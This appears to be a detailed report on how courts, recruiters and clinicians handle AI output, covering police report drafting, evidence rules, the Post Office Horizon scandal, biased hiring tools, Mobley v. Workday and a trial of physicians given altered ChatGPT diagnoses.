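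The software can mistake background noise for part of an incident. A Utah police department testing it got a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television nearby. Anyone would catch that error, but an officer could much more easily sign a report that attributes a statement to the wrong speaker or leaves out a "not".

A defence lawyer needs the AI's first draft as well as the signed report to find out whether the software or the officer introduced such an error. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep the original draft or a record of the officer's edits. An officer whose report contradicts the video could then blame the software, and nobody could check that claim or measure how often officers sign drafts unchanged. Since January 2026,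 California law has required police to disclose AI use in a report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself. Most other states have no such rule.

### When does a US court accept machine output?

One of the two main questions US federal courts ask about a machine's output is whether it is authentic. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party show this by describing a process and showing that it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines a proposal to abolish this rule. Critics say the rule's wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

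The other question is whether the output is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to base their opinions on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods properly. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out that the rule covers an expert who used AI but does not clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. His example is a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

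Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 tests to such output. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. Some civil liberties groups and lawyers responded that prosecutors already use AI output without experts, while others saw no problem yet. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

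In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward for now. It rewrote the draft so that a party would have to warn the other side in advance and, except in unusual circumstances, have an expert explain how the AI works. It also planned a small conference for autumn 2026. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

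The redraft seems sensible, but it would not have helped Dillon or Williams. The federal rules of evidence govern trials but not applications for arrest warrants, and both men's cases ended before trial. Even at trial, prosecutors can often leave the match out and rely on the witness who picked the defendant from a lineup. A duty to tell the judge reviewing the warrant application about the match and any evidence against it would cover far more of these cases.

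### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it a burden on prosecutors in cases where nobody had reason to doubt the computer.

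The Post Office scandal showed how the presumption can harm defendants. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system with no AI, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults.

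To rebut the presumption, Misra needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption was only partly to blame, because the Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew. But the presumption made that failure much more damaging, since without disclosure the defendants had almost no evidence to rebut it.

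The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform in January 2025 but had not replaced the presumption by the end of that year. Restoring the old rule would force prosecutors to prove that every till and phone worked. A narrower rule could require the party relying on the software to disclose its known faults, and to prove that it is reliable if the other side raises a specific doubt.

Showing a court that an AI system was working properly may not be enough, because the system can be wrong without being faulty. Copilot was probably running normally when it invented the West Ham match, and facial recognition software that returns an innocent lookalike is working as designed. The court also needs to know how often the system is wrong on similar inputs, such as grainy pictures from a restaurant camera.

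## Do recruiters follow AI recommendations that are biased or wrong?

In experiments, people choosing between equally good candidates mostly followed AI recommendations, even racially biased ones. There is less evidence on whether professional recruiters would follow a tool that preferred a clearly worse candidate. Following the tool can be the right choice, since some field experiments found that AI interviews helped recruiters choose better. Job applicants whom a screening tool ranks low usually get a standard rejection or no reply, so they can't tell whether anyone read their application.

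### From application to shortlist

A screening tool typically first parses the application, extracting facts such as employers, dates and skills into a database. A filter may then remove people who lack a fixed requirement, such as a work permit. A model scores the rest, and the software turns the scores into a ranking or into labels such as "recommend" and "do not recommend". The recruiter works from this list. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) warns against treating these steps as one "AI match score", because each can fail separately. For example, a good ranking model will still misplace an applicant if the parser misread a date.

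In 2024 only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review, according to a Resume Builder figure cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). At other companies, a person reviews the AI's ranking and can in principle pick anyone on it.

In practice, this difference can be small. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied positions that drew 2,404 applications on average. At one minute each, reading them all would take 40 hours. A recruiter who needs ten people to interview will probably start at the top of the list and stop after a hundred or so. The application in 600th place will go unread, even though nobody has rejected it. If that applicant was good, the recruiter has made an omission error without seeing the evidence. Low-ranked applicants have a better chance on shorter lists. The paper cites a study with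 fewer applications in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased tool when they do read the applications. They recruited 575 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three candidates to interview. The jobs covered 16 occupations, including well-paid ones such as nurse practitioner and low-paid ones such as housekeeper.

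A separate group of raters had confirmed that four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these four were white men, and the other two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The CVs signalled race or ethnicity through names and club memberships. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group got the majority.

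The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. Each participant first chose candidates without recommendations, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones in random order. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for the 1,526 scenarios analysed.

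| AI recommendation | White majority chosen, well-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants chose about evenly between the groups, and the gap between 41% and 54% in the low-paid jobs was not statistically significant. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its recommendations, with no significant difference between the two. When it was severely biased, they followed it slightly less closely but still chose candidates from the favoured group about 85% to 90% of the time.

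The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with a white majority. Every shortlist had room for at least one person from each group, so the gap between individual candidates' chances is smaller, though still large. At that rate, each white candidate gets an interview 95% of the time and each of the other candidates 55% of the time, compared with about 75% for everyone if the groups were treated equally.

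Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant were still sometimes influenced by them. They barely changed their choices when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices shifted by 49%. The analysis was exploratory, but participants may have missed the reversed bias because they did not expect it, whereas they recognised the stereotypes and resisted them.

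Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs, by up to 13%. The evidence for this is weak because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect was also on how stereotyped people's choices were, so it does not show that the test made them follow the AI less.

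### Would professional recruiters do the same?

Most of the Washington participants were not recruiters, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. The researchers discarded 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios because careless participants had picked the unqualified candidate. Each participant saw severe bias only once, whereas a recruiter who uses a tool for months has more chance to notice a pattern.

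It matters more that the candidates were equally qualified. This makes the effect of bias easy to measure, but it also let participants follow the AI without passing over anyone better. A recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie if you don't know that it depends on race. The experiment therefore shows that people let a biased tool break ties, but it doesn't show whether they would choose a weaker candidate on its advice. Ties are probably common when thousands apply, so biased tie-breaking could still do a lot of harm. To test wrong recommendations directly, researchers could give recruiters candidates of clearly different quality and have the AI sometimes recommend the worse one.

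In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The researchers report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from.

Staff would have agreed with some of the advice anyway, so this figure is not comparable with the one from Washington and does not show that deference was weaker. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it, so the advice had some influence. The professionals apparently either did not notice the difference between the two systems or did not act on it.

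### How pooled results can hide bias

In a Stanford-led study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from a real vendor, pymetrics, covering about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as "recommend". On average, 58% of applicants got that label.

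The researchers tested the labels for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule from US guidelines on employee selection. The rule divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also too large to be due to chance. It can prompt an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that the test is necessary for the job.

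The result depends on which applications the researchers group together. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for finance jobs.

| Jobs | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
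| Both together | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the test for both warehouse and finance jobs, because it disfavors white applicants in the first and Black applicants in the second, but it passes when the vendor pools the two. Favoring Black applicants for warehouse jobs does not help those who apply for finance jobs.

The pymetrics data showed a similar pattern. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applications and 58.3% of white ones, a passing ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had earlier reported similar passing results. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of Black applications and 15% of Asian applications, respectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield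 Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary, gives the last two figures as shares of applicants, but the paper counts applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact against them was 31%.

If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have received a "recommend" label. The true number could be higher, since only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The bias appeared even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

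The rule may soon lose its official backing because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action on part of the guidelines in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Employers and researchers could still use the calculation to look for bias.

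### What did employers do with the labels?

The Stanford-led study does not show what employers did with the AI's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues count a "do not recommend" label as a rejection because they think employers were very unlikely to consider those applicants further. That is plausible with more than 2,000 applications per position, but they also write that they don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations. Clients also saw the recommendations in different formats, some as red, yellow and green categories and others as five tiers.

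The study is therefore good evidence that a tool's output was biased, but it doesn't directly show whether recruiters deferred to it. Stanford HAI's summary overstates the result by describing the tools as shutting the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply. If recruiters often ignored the labels, fewer people lost an interview than the 40,800 figure suggests. The Washington experiment gives some reason to think recruiters would not have corrected the bias, but its participants could read every CV.

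The study also doesn't show whether the labels were wrong about individuals, because it didn't measure how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance. A model trained on current employees picks out people who play the games as those employees do, and some excellent applicants may play differently. Section 7 covers *Mobley v. Workday*, where a vendor's liability for such a tool is at issue.

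### Systemic rejection

An applicant who fails with one employer can normally hope for a different judgment from the next. That hope shrinks if they all use the same vendor. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the share rejected by all four is

$$0.5^4 = 6.25\%$$

If all four rely on one shared decision, it is 50%. The researchers use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where a person is rejected for every position they applied to. They count these cases from the tool's labels, so the number of these people an employer actually turned down is again unknown.

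Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The tool declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, about 3% of these applicants would have received no recommendation if the four decisions were independent, and about 42% if a single decision applied to all four positions. This comparison is rough because rates differed between positions, but the observed rate was also significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline for independent decisions. The vendor's models clearly tended to agree, though far less than if they had shared a single decision.

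Most applicants (84%) applied only once through pymetrics, so the tool could not reject them repeatedly. About 3,600 (10%) of the 35,700 people with four applications received no recommendation from the tool, as did about 21 (4%) of the 522 people with ten.

Part of the agreement arose because pymetrics let applicants play the games only once every 330 days and reused the results for later applications. Someone who played badly because of a headache could have that result count in their applications for most of a year. Some employers also shared a model, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

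Differences between applicants could also explain part of it. Four recruiters working independently would still reject many of the same people if those people lacked the skills for the jobs. The researchers argue against this with data from an older experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the experiment's designers made the applications about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for all the companies to reject. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of differences in ability.

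Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. That suggests people could escape systemic rejection by applying more widely. But in a simulation where people applied to positions connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to cut the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

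### Field evidence that AI can improve hiring

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest field experiment, run with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and a separate test, and decided whom to hire.

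About 97 of every 1,000 applicants received an offer after an AI interview, compared with 87 of every 1,000 after a human one, an increase of 12%. The increase probably does not reflect lower standards. Applicants assigned to AI were also 17% more likely to get the job and stay for at least a month, and among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to still be there after a month, although a month is a short time. A later version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

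The gains came with some drawbacks. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview. But 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI, and reports of gender discrimination fell from about 6% to 3%. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

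The experiment provides little evidence about deference because the AI gave the recruiters no recommendation. When an AI had conducted the interview, the recruiters relied less on the interview and more on the language test.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether recruiters should follow AI ratings. In its first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw a report on the interview, which rated each skill and gave an overall score, while others saw only the CV and a simple matching score. A hiring manager who did not know which group a candidate came from then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. 46% of the candidates chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others.

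Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker CV scores and stronger AI ratings, so they followed the AI. The report linked to the interview video and transcript, but recruiters on the platform typically did not open them. This is deference in the sense used in section 1, and it seems to have helped. The ratings were probably accurate enough to justify it, since an independent expert who scored 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown any ability in a skill.

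The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.5-point improvement runs from about 1 to 34 points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior engineering job, found a 20-point improvement, but its confidence interval includes zero. Both experiments measured success by whether applicants passed an interview, not by how they performed in the job. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the tool.

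About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it, so an employer can choose better from those who remain and still lose many good applicants. Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number of people who continued their application by 53%. Women and the most qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out.

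Recruiters can also rely too little on a good tool. Aka and colleagues describe a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers sometimes overrode the score from a job test. The people they hired left sooner than those the score would have selected, so encouraging more overrides would have made that employer's hiring worse, at least by this measure. Aka and colleagues also cite a study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning tool chose better candidates from CVs than human reviewers did and selected more applicants with unusual backgrounds for interviews.

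To find out which kind of tool it has, an employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants the tool ranked low, without showing the interviewers their scores, and count how many it would have wanted to hire. Later performance records for the people it hired are not enough on their own, because they leave out good applicants whom the tool ranked low.

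## Who is liable when an AI screen rejects an applicant?

US courts have not settled who is liable. An employer can argue that the tool only gave advice, and the vendor can argue that the employer made the decision. The applicant usually sees neither the score nor the reason for the rejection. In the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge has let applicants sue the vendor, Workday, directly, but no court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone.

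The employer is easier to hold liable than the screening vendor, because outsourcing its hiring does not exempt it from discrimination law. But an applicant rejected by a hundred employers would have to sue each of them, with little evidence against any one.

### Why the court let Mobley sue a vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

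He relied mainly on three federal laws, which cover race, age and disability. He alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Disparate impact is the legal term for a claim based on adverse impact, and it requires no proof of intent. The three laws apply to employers, "employment agencies" and "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that a software vendor is none of these.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it alleged too few facts, and Mobley rewrote it. She ruled on the new version that July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She concluded that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday only screened people who had already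 applied.

She accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. On her reading, a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the company uses staff or software. But if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor would not be an agent, because it would have no part in deciding whom to hire.

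Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but doesn't tell the employers it supplies. The lawyer conceded that employers who did not know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable for it.

She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because a vendor can know that its tool harms one group without intending the harm. He may revive them if he finds evidence of intent. A judge at this stage assumes that the alleged facts are correct and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish that the rest of his allegations are true.

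### The nationwide age claim

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, an applicant must meet three conditions:

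- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that it never recommends anyone, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" result could count as a denied recommendation even if a person made the final decision. She left it to the lawyers to work out whether "good" or "fair" would also count.

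Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, including some that no AI feature assessed. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the case. Applicants must name the employers they applied to, because Judge Lin accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company. Under a plan from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), an administrator compares those names with a private list of employers that used Workday's AI. A match shows that the employer used an AI feature, but the feature may not have scored that applicant.

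### Where the case stands in December 2026

| Claim or theory | Position |
|---|---|
| Workday as an employment agency | Dismissed, July 2024 |
| Workday as the employers' agent | Allowed, July 2024 |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed, July 2024 |
| Disparate impact on applicants over 40 | Allowed, March 2026 |
| Claims under California law | Allowed, June 2026 |
| Disability claim by an applicant with asthma who had cancer | Dismissed in March 2026, allowed in June |
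| Race claim by an Asian American applicant | Dismissed, June 2026 |
| Workday as an employer that screens its own staff with the same tools | Struck out, June 2026 |

The March ruling matters most for the age claim. Lin rejected Workday's argument that only employees, not applicants, can sue over disparate impact by age. She followed a 2017 decision from her own court, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country agree with Workday (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). An appeals court could still end the age claim later, regardless of the evidence about the tools.

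In June, Lin allowed applicants from other states to use California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the Asian American applicant lost her race claim on procedural grounds because she had added it without permission.

The disability claim shows how hard it is for outsiders to describe how an AI screen works. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that a tool could detect that an applicant has cancer or asthma. The applicant's lawyers then alleged that the tool could detect signs such as medical leave and gaps in employment, and Judge Lin let the claim proceed.

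In September the plaintiffs asked for class status, which would cover whole groups of applicants without each person having to join. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, the 15,000 claimants would have to sue individually, and few probably would.

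### How strong is Workday's defence?

Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, "Workday's AI" is not a single practice that affected everyone similarly. The pymetrics data in section 6 gives this some support, since adverse impact varied between positions even with one vendor.

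A long run of rejections also does not by itself show discrimination. The average position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications. If each employer interviewed ten people, an average applicant to 100 such jobs would have about a two-in-three chance of getting no interviews, even without discrimination. A rejection that arrives in the middle of the night suggests that software sent it, but the software may have been applying a fixed filter set by the employer, such as a required licence. Lin's spreadsheet example implies that Workday would not be liable for such a filter. Mobley needs statistics on many applicants, not just his own record.

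Workday's other main argument, which it made to HR Dive, is that its technology evaluates only job qualifications and not traits such as race, age or disability. This argument is weaker because, as the pymetrics results show, a tool can disadvantage a racial group even if applicants aren't asked their race. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's own screening uses pymetrics. Workday says the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

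Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs may struggle to get that evidence. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They advise other companies to arrange their testing in the same way. If the plaintiffs lose for lack of data, that will not show that the tools were fair.

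### Can a vendor be liable for a mere recommendation?

Lin's 2025 order suggests that a vendor can be the employer's agent even if its tool does not automatically reject anyone, since the tool may still take part in the decision. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes looking at how much weight a recommendation carries in practice. Under this test, the vendor is the employer's agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, even though they are formally free to, but not if they treat it as one input among several. The experiments in section 6 suggest that many recommendations would carry enough weight to make the vendor an agent.

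This test suits cases where recruiters defer to the tool, but it would be awkward to apply. A vendor that sells the same product to two customers could be the agent of one and not the other, depending on how carefully each customer's recruiters read CVs. The vendor could reduce this uncertainty by recording how often recruiters override its tool, which would also produce the evidence that applicants now lack.

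A second difficulty is that an agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but an employer cannot inspect a vendor's secret model. Chang answers that the employer needs only a right of control, which it keeps because it can override results, switch the feature off or end the contract. That test seems too easy to meet, since a customer can end almost any service contract. Asking which function the employer delegated, as Lin does, is a better way to tell an agent from an ordinary supplier.

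She is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow her rulings. California's employment regulations, discussed below, go further.

### Is a candidate score a consumer report?

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. They avoid the question of who made the decision by arguing that the rating is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for covering credit reports.

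If an AI screen's assessment of an applicant counts as a consumer report, the employer would have to tell the applicant about it and get permission, then provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Applicants could dispute errors, and they would not have to prove discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* argues that these duties can apply whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision.

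Eightfold replies that the Act does not cover software that analyses information that applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Whether the Act applies may depend on where the data comes from. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers. A company that adds outside information to an application is much more like a credit bureau than a company that only compares a CV with a job posting is.

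The plaintiffs filed the case in a California state court, but it is now in federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold moved to dismiss it in April 2026, which is the latest reported step.

Even a win would help with some errors more than others. An applicant who sees the report could show that the software misread a date or added someone else's job. Showing that a score of 2 should have been a 4 would be much harder, because nobody can check a score against a document (see section 1).

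### Three sets of hiring rules

Applicants can expect less help from federal agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, and in April an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, because the order did not change the discrimination laws. Cities and states have also written their own rules.

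| Rule | Who must act | What the applicant learns | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | That a tool will assess them, and which qualifications it considers. A summary of the bias audit is public | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025 | Employers and their agents, who may include vendors | Nothing automatically | The state's Civil Rights Department, and applicants through lawsuits |
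| Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026 | Employers | That the employer uses AI | The state's Department of Human Rights, and applicants through complaints and lawsuits |

None of the three entitles applicants to see their score or the reason for a rejection. Illinois requires notice to "an employee", but it lists recruitment and hiring among the uses that employers must disclose, so the duty presumably covers applicants too.

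New York City's law imposes the most specific duties but has the narrowest reach. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that considers the score one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply. But it may be misjudging how much weight it gives the score, since some participants in the University of Washington experiment who called the AI's advice unimportant still followed it.

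In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer may have no tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition.

Enforcement has been weak too. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, Mills reports, but New York's state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints will probably miss most cases, because applicants who get no notice have no reason to complain.

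California's and Illinois's rules cover AI recommendations more clearly. California's regulations cover systems that "facilitate" a human decision, and Illinois's definition of AI includes systems that generate recommendations. California also defines an agent as anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated system, which closely follows Lin's reasoning. California employers must keep the relevant records for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, which gives them a reason to disclose good results they might otherwise keep confidential.

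Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### What a pooled audit can miss

New York lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Combining data can hide bias. In the pymetrics data, the tool passed the four-fifths rule overall but failed it for some positions, and an audit of the pooled data would have reported only the overall pass.

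Auditing each employer separately would solve only part of the problem, because one employer may use the tool for both warehouse and finance jobs. A better audit would test each type of job and publish how many types failed. It could separately list jobs with too few applicants for a reliable result, instead of including them in an average.

New York's audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not test for the age and disability discrimination alleged in *Mobley*. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though applicants could use that result as evidence in a lawsuit.

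Pooling creates a risk for Mobley as well. Lin accepted in 2025 that the plaintiffs could use statistics to show a net effect across employers, even if some employers showed no effect, which helped them sue as a group. But if Workday's tools favour older applicants for some jobs and disadvantage them for others, the net effect could be close to zero, and people with good claims against particular employers could lose together. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in one employer's selection process. It did not decide whether balanced results across hundreds of employers would excuse a vendor.

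## Do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, even when they have been trained to use AI and can choose whether to consult it. They also reject a lot of correct advice. Nobody knows how often either happens in ordinary care, because hospitals rarely record what a clinician thought before seeing the AI's output. Researchers can check decisions more easily in medicine than in hiring, because a biopsy or the later course of an illness often reveals the right answer, whereas nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

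### The Lahore trial

Between June and August 2025, a team led from Lahore tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the suggestions unchanged for 22 of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other 22.

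According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for the final diagnosis and also for listing plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, and choosing sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's results are in the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

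| Measure | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

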